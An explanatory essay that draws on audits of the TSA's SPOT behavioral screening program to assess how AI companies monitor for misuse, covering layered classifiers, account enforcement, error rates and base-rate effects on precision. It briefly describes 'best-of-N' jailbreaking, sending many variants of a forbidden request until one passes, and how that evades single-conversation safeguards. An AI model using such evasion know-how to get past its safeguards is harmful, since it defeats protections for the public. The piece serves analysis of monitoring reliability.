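# What audits of behavioral threat screening imply for AI misuse monitoring

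## What are behavioral screening and AI misuse monitoring?

Behavioral threat screening means watching people for signs that they may intend harm and singling some of them out for closer attention. The FBI, the US Secret Service and Israel's airline El Al use elements of it. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens passengers at US airports, made it a separate job. Its program, Screening of Passengers by Observation Techniques (SPOT), stationed officers at checkpoints mainly to observe travelers and score their behavior. TSA began deploying SPOT nationally in fiscal year 2007 and later renamed it.

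AI misuse monitoring has a similar aim. Companies that offer AI systems such as ChatGPT and Claude scan users' messages and the systems' replies. They mainly use misuse classifiers, which are models that score a message, conversation or account for signs that someone is using an AI system to cause harm. Depending on the result, the company may withhold an answer, warn the user, close the account or, in the most serious cases, call the police.

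Behavioral screening and AI misuse monitoring both involve picking out a few dangerous people from a very large group using indirect signs. There is a long public record of how SPOT performed at this. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, examined the program from May 2008 to May 2010 and again from April 2012 to November 2013. The Office of Inspector General of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS OIG), the internal auditor of TSA's parent department, was also auditing SPOT during GAO's second examination.

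### How SPOT worked

Most checkpoint staff look for objects and check papers. TSA added SPOT to deter terrorists who might exploit that focus on prohibited items, according to GAO's *Aviation Security* (2010). TSA officials took part of the idea from El Al and added a point system, which they hoped would make officers' judgments more objective.

Officers gave points for behavioral indicators, which are observable signs, such as avoiding eye contact, that a screening program treats as evidence of bad intent. TSA trained its officers to recognize 94 signs of stress, fear, deception and the like. GAO left the specific indicators out of its public reports because TSA regards them as sensitive security information. Recruits normally needed a year's experience as ordinary TSA screeners. They then had four days in a classroom and three days of practice on the job, followed by a test. They had to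 memorize every item on the checklist and its point value because they added up the points in their heads at the checkpoint.

Officers typically worked in pairs. They scanned everyone waiting in line, even when the checkpoint was busy, and compared each person's behavior with what was normal for that place and time. They also "walked the line," starting casual conversations, particularly with travelers who had already shown an indicator on the checklist. Most of these conversations resolved the officers' concerns without further action. TSA estimated that an officer needed less than 30 seconds to observe an average passenger.

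If a passenger's points passed a set threshold, the pair made a referral, meaning they passed the passenger on to a further stage. Both officers had to agree that the total was over the threshold, but they could reach that conclusion from different indicators.

GAO's *Aviation Security* (2013) reports that, according to TSA, a referral took 13 minutes on average. After the passenger walked through the metal detector, staff took them and any traveling companions aside. Staff patted the passenger down, searched their belongings and checked their travel documents. Meanwhile, the behavior detection officers kept watching and counting as they held what TSA called a "casual conversation," a voluntary, informal interview that was supposed to reveal the reason for the behavior.

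SPOT officers called the police when a passenger passed a second, higher threshold or when something else came up, such as a forged identity document. They could not arrest anyone themselves. They explained their concern to a police officer, who could decline to come, let the passenger go, ask questions, run a check in the FBI's criminal records database, or detain or arrest the person. Whatever the police did, TSA's senior official at the airport decided whether the passenger could go on to the gate. TSA had no authority over local police, and GAO noted in 2010 that TSA could not require them to report what happened to the people its officers referred. SPOT officers might therefore never learn whether a suspicion had been right.

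TSA tried the program out at several New England airports in 2003 and 2004, then sent 644 officers to 42 airports between November 2006 and June 2007. By fiscal year 2012 the program had about 3,000 officers at 176 of the more than 450 airports TSA regulates, though they did not cover every checkpoint. Annual spending rose from $21 million in fiscal year 2007 to about $200 million from 2010 on, and GAO put the total through 2012 at about $900 million, nearly four-fifths of it for staff. An estimated 1.3 billion people passed through checkpoints at the SPOT airports in fiscal years 2011 and 2012. Officers sent only a small fraction of travelers to referral screening. A DHS dataset covering January 2006 to October 2010 contains 247,630 referrals. In 2013 GAO concluded that the available evidence did not support the use of the indicators and urged TSA to limit the program's funding, but DHS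 disagreed.

### How AI companies monitor for misuse

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, describe their monitoring in policies, help pages and system cards (the safety documents that developers publish with new models). Together, these sources, mostly from 2025 and 2026, give a fairly detailed account of the process.

AI misuse monitoring starts while the model is still answering. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a two-tier system for cybersecurity and for biological or chemical weapons. A fast "topical" classifier checks the messages in every conversation only for whether they concern one of those areas. If they do, they go to a slower model, the "safety reasoner," which places the response in a taxonomy of threats and blocks it if the category is high-risk. For some higher-risk uses, OpenAI adds classifiers that read the model's activations,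 the internal numbers it computes as it produces text. When the activations suggest that harmful content is coming, the system stops sending text to the user until a separate check confirms this or rules it out.

Anthropic's classifiers are versions of Claude, each with instructions or special training to detect one type of violation, and several can run at once. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) lists gentler responses than blocking. If a user seems to be trying to produce spam or malware, the system can steer the reply by adding instructions to the system prompt, the standing text that guides the model's behavior. In a narrow set of cases, it stops Claude from replying at all. With Claude Fable 5, one of the company's 2026 models, the system may also respond to a flag, such as one on a biology question, by switching the user to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Improving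 Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) calls this a "fallback".

All this is automatic and takes place within a single conversation, so it can miss misuse spread across many. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of "best-of-N" jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of one forbidden request in the hope that one gets through. Any single attempt may look unremarkable. Espionage and extortion campaigns may also be detectable only across many requests. In June 2026, the company therefore began requiring that prompts and outputs for its most capable models be stored for 30 days, including for organizations that had previously used Claude with no storage.

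Many of those organizations, especially in regulated industries, found this hard to accept. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a compromise in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. A customer can keep the data in its own cloud account while Anthropic's automated systems analyze a rolling window of traffic. Flags go to the customer's staff, and no Anthropic employee needs to read anything. Until the new system is ready, eligible customers can use the Fable models without having their data stored.

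Hierarchical summarization is one method for reviewing stored interactions. A model summarizes each interaction, then analyzes the summaries together for signs that an account is being misused in ways that no single exchange would show, such as an automated influence operation. Anthropic used this method to monitor the tool that lets Claude operate a computer. It identified suspect users from the summaries and took enforcement action only when review confirmed a violation. Its investigators also look for unusual spikes in an account's activity and compare their own records with outside reports about hackers.

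At this stage, suspicion falls on a person, or at least an account, rather than on a single message. OpenAI sends accounts that reach certain risk thresholds to deeper automated review and sometimes to manual review. Repeated attempts to chain software exploits together and repeated requests for practical help with dangerous biology can both count against an account. The company may then monitor the account more closely, apply stricter blocking, invite the user to apply for a program for verified professionals, restrict some capabilities, or suspend or ban the account. The model also refuses a wider range of requests from accounts that OpenAI rates as higher risk. OpenAI concedes that account-level enforcement is "a coarse tool" in a field where attackers and defenders make similar requests.

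According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data*, the company keeps flagged chats for up to two years and the classifiers' scores for up to seven. TSA's database of SPOT referrals held no personal identifying information about passengers, but the agency could share referral details with police agencies through a separate system.

Humans review conversations at the later stages. By default, no Anthropic employee can read the conversations that the company retains under its 30-day rule. A small group of approved reviewers can open them through a controlled route, for instance after an automated flag, and the system logs each access. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* describes a special channel for threats of violence, in which a small trained team reviews the conversations of users who seem to be planning to harm others and can ban those users. According to OpenAI's more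 recent *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), the reviewers look at the flagged exchange, the conversation around it and the user's behavior over time. They may dismiss the case, escalate it to a deeper investigation that assesses the level of risk against structured criteria, or ban the user. If the conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others," OpenAI notifies the police.

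OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* lists less severe outcomes, such as warnings and limits on access. It also says that a case can begin with a report from another user as well as with a classifier. Both companies let people appeal.

AI misuse monitoring resembles SPOT. Both screen everyone briefly, examine a few people more closely, and can end in a referral to the police. A classifier ought to have better evidence than a SPOT officer, who had half a minute to observe someone's demeanor. It processes the person's own words, sometimes from hours of conversation, and occasionally these include the plan itself. But people also write about violence in fiction, in history essays and in anger, as OpenAI acknowledges, and a reviewer usually cannot ask them what they meant.

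Both companies withhold a good deal of information. OpenAI's system card is the public summary of an internal report, and the company considers the report's other details unsuitable for release, partly because attackers could use them. OpenAI says that its enforcement thresholds vary between products and will change, but it does not disclose them. It also has not published the criteria its investigators use to rate a risk of violence. It does test its misuse monitor on a deliberately difficult set of examples, made up of borderline cases from real traffic, conversations that its investigators want the system to catch, and synthetic cases. The results help show how the monitor handles hard cases, but they cannot show how many ordinary users it flags by mistake.

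Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* gives counts of enforcement actions, including 11.4 million banned accounts in the first half of 2026, but no error rates for the classifiers that contributed to them. An older statement, *Preventing and monitoring model misuse*, says that Anthropic's enforcement team regularly audits the classifiers, but it gives no results. TSA kept its indicators from the public for similar reasons. In TSA's case, however, GAO's auditors could access the program's data and write a restricted version of each report that included the sensitive details.

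### Three claims behind a flag

A flag is a decision, by a person or a classifier, to single someone out for closer attention. Flags can mean very different things. A flag from OpenAI's topical classifier means only that a conversation is about a subject such as biology, which is barely an accusation. A more serious flag may mean that the content breaks a rule, that it would help someone do harm, or that the user intends harm.

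Whether content breaks a rule is the easiest of these to check, because a reviewer can compare the conversation with the written policy. Reviewers may still disagree, since policies are vague in places, but they don't have to guess at anyone's state of mind.

Whether an answer would help someone do harm depends on what it adds to what they could already do and on what else they would need. OpenAI's safety reasoner attempts roughly this assessment when it sorts responses by threat category. An answer can be dangerous even if the person asking is not. For example, OpenAI restricts ordinary users' access to help with troubleshooting respiratory virus experiments, which many honest researchers need. It verifies some of these researchers and gives them wider access, which makes sense only if the original restriction was not a judgment about their motives.

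Intent is the hardest to establish, because it concerns what is in someone's mind and what they will do later. SPOT's purpose was to detect it. GAO reported that TSA's strategic plan included the phrase "finding individuals with the intent to do harm." OpenAI separates intent from rule-breaking in its account of violent threats. Its reviewers ask whether the activity violates policy and whether the user may carry out an act of violence. The company says it needs human review partly because automated systems may pick up signals of concern "without fully capturing intent or nuance."

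Breaking a rule, seeking help that could enable harm, and intending harm don't always occur together. A security tester who has not applied for verified access asks for a working exploit against a client's server. The request may break the rules and the answer could help an attacker, but the tester means no harm. A man furious with his boss types a death threat that he will forget within hours. That may break a rule against threats, but no reply from the model would make him more dangerous. Someone who is planning an attack asks when the building opens on Saturdays. No rule forbids the question, and the answer is on the building's website. OpenAI allows for something like this last case by keeping its criteria for calling the police flexible, since a user may never mention the target, means and timing of an attack.

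Evidence that someone broke a rule can be mistaken for evidence that they are dangerous. A SPOT referral began with a suspicion about intent, but the search that followed could turn up a forged document or an illegal item. Such a find proves that the passenger broke a law, but it is much weaker evidence that the officers had spotted someone who meant to attack an aircraft. An AI company risks the same confusion if it treats a count of policy violations as a count of dangerous users. The distinction also affects how the company may fairly respond. It may block an answer that would be harmful in the wrong hands, but it may warn a user only if they broke a rule. Because a police report implies something about the user, the company needs evidence about that person before making one.

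### Measuring the errors

Any screening method sorts cases into four groups, depending on whether a case is a real threat and whether the method flags it. The table uses an invented example of 1,000 accounts, 100 of which are real threats.

| | Real threat | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 80 (caught) | 45 (false positives) |
| **Not flagged** | 20 (missed) | 855 (rightly left alone) |

Four measures follow from it:

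- **Base rate** is the share of the screened population that really poses the threat: 100 out of 1,000, or 10 percent. Real threats are usually far rarer than that.
- **Sensitivity** is the share of real threats that the method flags: 80 out of 100, or 80 percent.
- **False positive rate** is the share of harmless cases that the method flags: 45 out of 900, or 5 percent.
- **Precision** is the share of flagged cases that are real threats: 80 out of 125, or 64 percent.

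The false positive rate is calculated over all the harmless cases, most of which are never flagged, while precision is calculated over only the flagged ones. People often confuse the two and assume that a false positive rate of 5 percent means 5 percent of the people flagged are innocent. In the table, that share is 36 percent, since 45 of the 125 flagged accounts are harmless.

Companies sometimes also publish the share of all traffic that triggers a safeguard. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's early figure that more than 95 percent of Fable sessions involved no fallback. The safeguard could therefore have disrupted fewer than 5 percent of sessions, but the figure doesn't measure how many of those were harmless or how many harmful sessions the safeguard missed.

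Filling in the table for a real program requires knowing the truth about each case, or at least about a fair sample. Reviewers can fill in the top row, because they already look at flagged cases. The bottom row is harder. A passenger whom SPOT officers did not refer went through ordinary screening and caught a flight, and nobody had reason to ask whether the officers had missed something. Most conversations that no classifier flags also go unread. A company can therefore estimate precision from its own review queue, if its reviewers judge well, but it needs to examine some unflagged conversations to estimate sensitivity.

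Which column a user belongs in also depends on what "real threat" means. Suppose it meant only that the user had broken a rule, and investigators later established that 8 of the 125 flagged users had intended to hurt someone. The same flags would have a precision of 64 percent for rule-breaking and about 6 percent for intent to hurt someone.

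## Could behavioral signs pick out dangerous passengers?

TSA put behavior detection officers into airports across the country before anyone had tested whether they could recognize a dangerous passenger. The trial at New England airports in 2003 and 2004 examined only whether an airport could run the program. TSA told GAO in 2010 that nobody had rigorously validated a large security screening program based on behavior. Validation means testing whether a method detects what its users say it detects, in the conditions where they use it. In 2007, DHS had hired a contractor to try to validate SPOT, but the results did not appear until April 2011, when TSA already had about 3,000 of these officers. Until then, the best evidence came from psychology.

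### Research on detecting lies

Psychologists test how well people detect lies by asking observers to judge whether someone is telling the truth. If half the statements are lies, observers who guess will be right about 50 percent of the time. For its 2013 audit, GAO reviewed four meta-analyses, which together combined the results of more than 400 studies from the previous 60 years. Three found an average accuracy of 54 percent, and GAO interpreted the fourth as showing accuracy no better than chance.

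In one of the meta-analyses, the psychologists Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo (2006) found that professionals trained in fields such as law enforcement were as poor at the task as people with no such training. A likely reason is that liars behave much like people who are telling the truth. Maria Hartwig and Bond (2011) found only weak correlations between lying and the signs that researchers have studied most, including fidgeting, shifts in posture and lack of eye contact. Siegfried Sporer and Barbara Schwandt (2007) reported that in experiments people move their hands, feet and legs less when they lie, although many people expect the opposite.

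TSA had much of this research in its own files. The American Civil Liberties Union, an advocacy group that had long opposed the program, sued for TSA's records and received more than 13,000 pages. The ACLU's *Bad Trip* (2017) compares the studies with a copy of the SPOT checklist that leaked to the press in 2015. Officers looked for a fast blink rate, but a paper in the files reported that people blinked less when they lied. The checklist also included both "widely open staring eyes" and little or no direct eye contact. The ACLU chose its extracts to make a case, but they agree with GAO's independent findings.

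Bond and DePaulo concluded that people who badly want others to believe them look deceptive whether or not they are lying. A traveler who has a flight to catch and has just attracted an officer's attention may well want to be believed that badly.

Lying is also different from planning an attack, and researchers knew even less about detecting plans. In 2008 JASON, an independent group of scientists that advises the US government, reviewed behavior detection for the Department of Defense, including the methods used in SPOT. According to GAO, JASON found no compelling evidence that human observers could detect fear or nervousness from a distance in working conditions, and no scientific evidence for using such signals to infer what someone intends or will do.

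JASON also criticized how programs counted their successes. Suppose an officer notices a nervous man and the police find drugs in his bag. The program records a success, but nobody has established that the drugs made him nervous.

The National Research Council, which advises the government on science, reached a similar view in the same year. It judged the evidence linking outward signs to mental states strongest for simple emotions, weak for deception, and nonexistent for something as complex as terrorist intent. Someone using SPOT to find attackers had to infer an emotion from a sign and then a plan from that emotion, and the research gave some support to only the first inference.

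Little evidence from airports contradicted this. GAO found a small 2010 study of a similar program in another country, but the study's researchers attributed their apparently favorable first result mostly to profiling.

### The 2011 comparison with random screening

DHS's contractor, the American Institutes for Research, designed a test to compare passengers picked by the usual SPOT procedure with passengers picked at random. For the random group, officers were to pick the first passenger to cross a marker at the entrance to a checkpoint line at set times and give that person the full referral screening, whatever their score. Between December 2009 and October 2010, officers at 43 airports screened 71,589 passengers picked at random and picked 23,265 others by the usual procedure.

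The basic idea of comparing SPOT with random searches was sound, because any program that searches enough people will find some with forged papers or drugs. The researchers counted a passenger as "high-risk" if they had a fraudulent document, had a serious prohibited or illegal item, or were arrested. They also used a measure that combined all three.

SPOT performed 4 to 52 times better than random selection, depending on the measure. Willis (2011), who managed the research for DHS, told a House subcommittee in *Testimony of Mr. Larry Willis* that SPOT was nine times more likely to identify a high-risk traveler, and that officers had needed to engage about 50,000 fewer people to do it.

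GAO obtained the data and the study plans, and concluded that the results could not demonstrate SPOT's effectiveness. The first problem was the choice of airports. The contractor had proposed sampling from 143 airports, grouped by size and other characteristics, so that the results would apply to the whole program. That would have taken more time and effort, and TSA instead used 43 airports whose local officials had volunteered. Managers there chose which checkpoints would use random selection, and when. Airports that volunteer may have more motivated officers or better relations with the police, so the results cannot be generalized to all 176 SPOT airports.

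The data also came in unevenly. TSA started with 24 airports and added one in March 2010. In July, when it was still short of randomly picked passengers, it added another 18. Officers screened 2,767 people at random in December 2009 and 20,561 in August 2010. As a result, 61 percent of the random group came from July, August and September, compared with 33 percent of the SPOT group. If summer crowds contain more families on vacation and fewer people with forged papers, random selection would have looked worse because a larger share of it took place in summer.

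Some officers did not select people randomly. At one airport, they called out whatever number came to mind, such as "seven," and took the seventh passenger. Officials at several airports excluded types of passengers they thought it unreasonable to search. The contractor visited only 17 of the 43 airports to check the work, nine of them in the last two months, when it was too late to correct much. Not all of these errors would have favored SPOT. If the excluded passengers really were low-risk, leaving them out would have made random selection look more productive than it was.

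A more serious weakness was that the officers knew how each passenger had been picked. They had reason to expect little from passengers chosen at random and may have searched them less thoroughly. The contractor had trained the officers to treat everyone alike but acknowledged that it could not fully control what they did. A member of the expert panel that reviewed the study for DHS suggested having some officers select the passengers and others screen them. Tests of AI misuse classifiers need the same precaution, because a reviewer who knows that the classifier flagged a conversation may look harder for something wrong with it.

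### How unequal starting points inflate arrests

The scoring made the arrest figures an unfair comparison between passengers picked by SPOT and those picked at random. Passengers picked by SPOT already had enough points for a referral, while those picked at random typically had none or very few. Officers kept adding points during the search and called the police at the same total for both groups, so SPOT passengers needed far fewer additional points to reach it.

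An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose officers search passengers who reach 10 points and call the police at 15. They search 10,000 people selected by SPOT, who all have exactly 10 points, and 10,000 selected at random, who have none. The two groups are equally dangerous and behave identically during the search. In each group, 2,000 people gain at least 5 points during the search, and 100 of those gain at least 15. The police arrest one in 20 of the people they question.

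| | Picked by SPOT | Picked at random |
|---|---|---|
| Passengers searched | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Points at the start | 10 | 0 |
| Further points needed for a police call | 5 | 15 |
| Passengers who reach the police threshold | 2,000 | 100 |
| Arrests | 100 | 5 |

SPOT seems to be 20 times better at finding people to arrest because the police had 20 times as many chances to arrest someone. The groups differ only in the score they started with.

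The real study was less extreme than this, because officers also called the police when they found something illegal, whatever the passenger's score. But GAO confirmed that officers referred randomly picked passengers to the police far less often, and judged that the arrest result "may be considerably inflated." It also found that police arrested the two groups largely for different reasons, which suggested that officers had not screened them alike. The researchers could have avoided the problem by having officers call the police about passengers in either group only when they found a serious prohibited or illegal item.

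The arrest ratio was also imprecise because arrests were rare. Willis put the rate among randomly picked travelers at 1 in 10,000, which implies only about seven arrests in the random group, so a few more or fewer would have changed the ratio considerably.

SPOT's advantage over random selection shrinks when arrests are left out. GAO notes that on fraudulent documents and serious prohibited or illegal items alone, DHS's researchers reported that SPOT was only "slightly more likely" to succeed than random selection. That difference may reflect some real skill, but officers with no skill at picking passengers could have produced it by searching SPOT passengers more thoroughly.

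Even a flawless comparison could not have settled whether behavioral signs identify attackers, because none of the outcomes was an attempt to attack an aircraft. Attackers are so rare that researchers have to count something else, and people carrying forged papers or drugs at least have something to hide from security staff. But the researchers had no evidence that smugglers and attackers show the same signs. TSA's November 2012 plan for measuring the program listed the relationship between these outcomes and actual terrorists as something to establish. TSA had collected no data on that relationship and did not expect to be able to measure it precisely.

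### Testing the indicators one by one

DHS's contractor also used nearly five years of SPOT referrals to test whether each of 41 indicators predicted any of the same four outcomes.

For each pairing, the researchers divided passengers by whether they showed the indicator and whether they had the outcome. They then calculated an odds ratio, which is the odds of the outcome among passengers who showed the indicator divided by the odds among those who did not. If 20 out of 10,000 passengers who avoided eye contact had forged documents, compared with 10 out of 10,000 who made eye contact, the odds ratio would be about 2. A ratio above 1 is a positive relationship, meaning that passengers who showed the indicator were more likely to have the outcome, and a ratio below 1 means they were less likely to have it.

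The contractor reported that 14 of the 41 indicators had a statistically significant positive relationship with at least one outcome, and that the other 27 had no consistent relationship with any. When GAO ran the analysis on the full set of records, it found that 18 indicators had a positive relationship with at least one outcome, 20 had a negative relationship with at least one, and five had no relationship with any.

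Those numbers add up to 43 because two indicators fell into both groups. This can happen because each indicator could be related to any of four outcomes. For instance, agitated people might be arrested more often because they get into arguments with the police, while people carrying forged passports might take care to stay calm. Agitation would then be positively related to arrest and negatively related to fraudulent documents.

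The 20 negative results suggest that TSA officers were giving points for behavior that was less common among the passengers who turned out to have something to hide. But they don't prove that these behaviors are signs of innocence among passengers in general, because everyone in the records had already scored enough for a referral or come to officers' attention in some other way. A passenger in the records who hadn't shown a particular sign had usually shown others. If those others were stronger evidence, the sign would look negative by comparison, even if it were slightly more common among smugglers than among the public.

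DHS objected that GAO's different statistical techniques had introduced error and made its conclusions "misleading." GAO replied that it had first repeated the contractor's analysis with the contractor's own techniques and had largely reproduced the results. The contractor had split the records into two random halves and analyzed each separately to guard against chance findings. GAO thought this a poor choice when the outcomes were so rare, since halving the data makes real relationships harder to detect. Chance is unlikely to explain the larger numbers that GAO found. Testing 41 indicators against four outcomes means 164 tests, and about eight would be significant by chance at the usual 5 percent level, whereas GAO found at least 38.

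The records were a bigger problem for both sides. Officers had learned 94 signs, but the database let them enter only eight behaviors and six signs of deception for each passenger. It also lacked automatic checks for missing or impossible entries. If an officer left out a sign for lack of space, the analysis would treat the passenger as not having shown it. GAO had concluded in 2010 that nobody could use these records to test whether the behaviors predicted outcomes. TSA then improved the database, but the contractor's data predated the changes.

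GAO applied the same warning to its own reanalysis, which it did to check DHS's work, not to establish which indicators were good. It said the study did not support a conclusion that the indicators "can or cannot be used" to identify threats. So neither the 18 positive results nor the 20 negative ones reliably show what officers should have looked for.

### Differences between officers

A checklist can only work consistently if the people using it see the same things. Willis told Congress that officers used the indicators at about the same rates from year to year, across seasons, and at large and small airports, and took this as initial evidence of reliability.

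GAO found that individual officers referred passengers at very different rates. It examined 2,199 officers at 49 airports over fiscal years 2011 and 2012, and adjusted for the hours each had spent on SPOT. Officers averaged 1.6 referrals per 160 hours, or roughly a month of full-time work, but individual rates ranged from 0 to 26. Calls to the police averaged 0.2 per 160 hours and ranged from 0 to 8. At least 76 officers had no part in any referral in two years. This variation doesn't necessarily contradict Willis, since groups of airports can have similar averages even if the officers within them behave very differently.

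The airport where an officer worked explained more of the variation than anything else. Officers' experience, performance scores, education and other personal characteristics together explained only 3 percent. How busy the checkpoints were did not fully account for the gaps between airports. TSA suggested that airports also differed in their passengers, airlines and how readily the police responded, but it could not supply data for the right period to test this.

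Some of the spread in referral rates may have been justified, because an officer at a large international airport sees different people from one at a regional airport and might rightly refer more of them. Or officers may have been applying different standards. Referral rates alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right. That requires a test of inter-rater reliability, which is how consistently different reviewers judge the same case. TSA could, for example, have shown several officers the same checkpoint video and compared their scores. Its 2012 plan included such a test, but TSA had not run it by the 2013 audit.

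There were good reasons to expect a poor result. Of 25 officers GAO interviewed, 21 said different officers could interpret certain behaviors differently, and TSA's headquarters staff agreed that some definitions were subjective. Four of the officers thought newer colleagues might be quicker to see a sign. TSA sent teams to airports to check that officers followed procedure, but the teams looked at things like paperwork and dress, and their job did not include making sure officers read the signs the same way.

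Before the 2011 study began, the contractor proposed working with officers to define the indicators better, but TSA went ahead without that step. This weakens the study further, because if two officers would score the same passenger differently, an average result for the whole program is weak evidence of how well either of them can screen passengers.

### The 2017 evidence review

After the 2013 audit, TSA cut the program's funding and shortened its list to 36 indicators, including how a person swallows and how wide their eyes are open. TSA also assembled 178 sources that it said supported particular indicators, and GAO reviewed all of them in 2017.

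To count as valid evidence, a source had to be original research that met generally accepted standards and applied to the indicator TSA had cited it for. GAO classed most of the sources, 137 in all, as news articles, opinion pieces, presentations by police and industry groups, and screenshots of medical websites, none of which were research. Another 21 were literature reviews and similar publications, which might mention research but contained no original data to assess. The remaining 20 were original studies, but five fell short of accepted standards, and 12 of the other 15 did not apply to the indicators they were cited for.

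The three remaining valid sources supported eight of the 36 indicators, seven of which had only one source each. TSA had no valid evidence for the other 28. Even for the eight, a relevant study falls far short of showing that officers can use the indicator at a busy checkpoint.

One difficulty was that nobody knew where some indicators had come from. According to the ACLU, TSA convened a panel of experts in 2013 to review the literature on how suicide attackers behave just before an attack. Documents from several organizations, including the FBI and the Marine Corps, contained similar lists of warning signs. The panel warned against treating this agreement as confirmation, because it could not tell whether the organizations had compiled their lists independently or copied them.

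### DHS's objections

DHS rejected the 2013 audit's reading of the science, and its letter in reply contains several arguments that deserve an answer.

Its main objection to the deception research was that most of it took place in laboratories, where volunteers had little at stake when they lied. A person on a suicide mission has far more at stake and might show more signs of deception. This is a fair concern about any laboratory finding. GAO answered that the meta-analyses also covered high-stakes situations, such as a police interview with an accused murderer, and included police officers as observers. Bond and DePaulo had also found accuracy close to 50 percent for high-stakes lies. However, none of this research involved terrorists at a checkpoint, so it gives a reason to doubt SPOT but doesn't test it directly.

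DHS also argued that the research was irrelevant because SPOT was not meant to catch liars. Officers looked for simple emotions such as fear and stress, and sent people who showed them for a closer search. DHS could cite the National Research Council, which had found the best evidence for those emotions. GAO pointed out that TSA's own plans described the aim as finding people who intend to do harm. DHS's argument makes the 54 percent figure less relevant, but it does not show that fear or stress indicates an intent to do harm. Many passengers are afraid of flying, late, or worried about immigration officers, so even an officer who detected fear perfectly would need some further reason to think that a frightened passenger was dangerous.

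Another objection was that GAO had ignored what passengers say. Research on verbal signs is more encouraging than research on body language, especially when interviewers ask questions that a liar has not prepared for. GAO replied that SPOT officers interviewed passengers after selecting them, and that passengers did not have to answer. This is only partly convincing, since officers also chatted with people in line before referring them. But those exchanges were brief, and SPOT did not use the interview techniques that had shown promise.

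DHS said it had more supporting research that it had not published for security reasons. GAO had reviewed the material that officials provided, including a classified survey of the literature, and had not changed its conclusion. DHS also quoted a 2013 RAND report by Paul Davis and colleagues, who saw "current value and unrealized potential" in behavioral indicators. They were referring to a much broader range of methods than SPOT, including tracking mobile devices and online activity. They also said they could not judge SPOT because too little about it was public.

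DHS maintained that the flaws in the 2011 study were too small to affect the result and that the expert panel agreed with the study's conclusion. The panel had few complaints about how the contractor carried out the research. But panel members had not seen the full data or the final report, and several had reservations about the conclusions. Some suggested moving the results for individual indicators to an appendix. In its report, the panel called for presenting the study as "a first step in a broader evaluation process."

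DHS had a stronger case if it meant only that nobody had proved SPOT useless. The auditors found only that TSA had not demonstrated that the program worked. Flaws in a study that supports a method are not evidence that the method fails. The deception research makes it unlikely that officers could do what TSA hoped, but it does not rule out that some of them, using some of the signs, did better than chance.

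Finding out whether behavioral signs could pick out dangerous passengers would have required a better test, and TSA described part of one in a 2012 plan. The plan proposed sending actors through referral screening with a task stressful enough to imitate what a real attacker might feel, then counting how many the officers caught. TSA would know who the actors were, so it could also count those the officers missed. When TSA completed the plan, nine years after it began trying out SPOT, it had no data from any such test.

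## Why are most people flagged for a rare threat innocent?

Even if TSA had run its test with actors and the officers had caught nine out of ten, most of the passengers they referred at real checkpoints would still have been innocent, because almost no passengers are attackers. An AI company faces the same problem when it looks for the few users who are planning serious violence.

### From error rates to precision

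Precision, the share of flagged cases that are real threats, depends on the base rate (b), the sensitivity (s) and the false positive rate (f). Of everyone screened, a share b × s are real threats with a flag, and a share (1 − b) × f are harmless people with a flag. Dividing the real threats flagged by everyone flagged gives:

precision = (b × s) / (b × s + (1 − b) × f)

A hypothetical company has 100 million users, 1,000 of whom are planning serious harm. Its classifier has a sensitivity of 90 percent and a false positive rate of 0.1 percent.

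| | Planning serious harm | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 900 | 99,999 | 100,899 |
| **Not flagged** | 100 | 99,899,001 | 99,899,101 |
| **Total** | 1,000 | 99,999,000 | 100,000,000 |

Precision is 900 out of 100,899, or about 0.9 percent. For every dangerous user it flags, the company flags about 111 harmless ones.

Most flagged users are innocent because dangerous users are very rare, not because the classifier is bad. A flag raises the chance that a user is dangerous from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 112, nearly a 900-fold increase. If flagged users were only 30 times more likely than average to be dangerous, the chance would be about 1 in 3,300.

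For half of its flags to be right, the company could wrongly flag only about nine harmless users in a million. Even the example's false-positive rate of 0.1 percent is optimistic. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) reports a monitor that, at one setting, flagged 5.44 percent of harmless records of AI agents at work.

The example also counts users, not messages. If a classifier wrongly flagged a random 0.1 percent of harmless messages, about 63 percent of people who sent 1,000 harmless messages would get at least one flag.

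Nobody knows how many users are planning serious harm. If there were 10,000 instead of 1,000, precision would be about 8 percent, and if there were 100, it would be about 0.09 percent. When threats are this rare, precision is almost proportional to the base rate, so an estimate of precision is only as reliable as the estimate of the base rate.

### The polygraph study

US agencies faced this problem when they used polygraphs to look for spies among their staff. A polygraph records heart rate and other bodily responses while someone answers questions, and an examiner uses these to judge whether the person is lying. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) works out what would happen if an agency tested 10,000 employees, 10 of whom were spies.

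The study committee assumed a more accurate test than it thought the polygraph could be in practice. If one liar and one truthful person were picked at random, the assumed test would rate the liar as more deceptive 90 percent of the time. The agency still has to decide how suspicious a result must be to count as a failure. The committee calculated the outcome for a strict threshold, meant to catch most spies, and for a lenient one, meant to spare loyal employees.

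| | Strict threshold | Lenient threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail | 8 | 2 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
| Loyal employees who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
| Loyal employees who pass | 8,392 | 9,951 |
| Precision | 0.5% | 4.9% |

Under the strict threshold, about 200 loyal employees fail for every spy caught. Under the lenient threshold, nearly all loyal employees pass, but so do eight of the ten spies, and 39 of the 41 people who fail are still innocent. The lenient threshold classifies more than 99.5 percent of employees correctly, which is less than the 99.9 percent that passing everyone would achieve.

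These figures come from a statistical model, and the committee warned against taking such calculations literally. But it found that the base rate mattered much more than the test's accuracy or the threshold. If an equally accurate test were given to 10,000 criminal suspects, half of them guilty, between 83 and 98 percent of those who failed would be guilty. So a detective who has seen the polygraph work on suspects has little reason to expect it to work on a laboratory's entire staff.

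The committee concluded that the polygraph was too inaccurate for federal agencies to rely on when screening employees. Congress directed the Department of Energy to revise its polygraph program with the study in mind, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* (2009).

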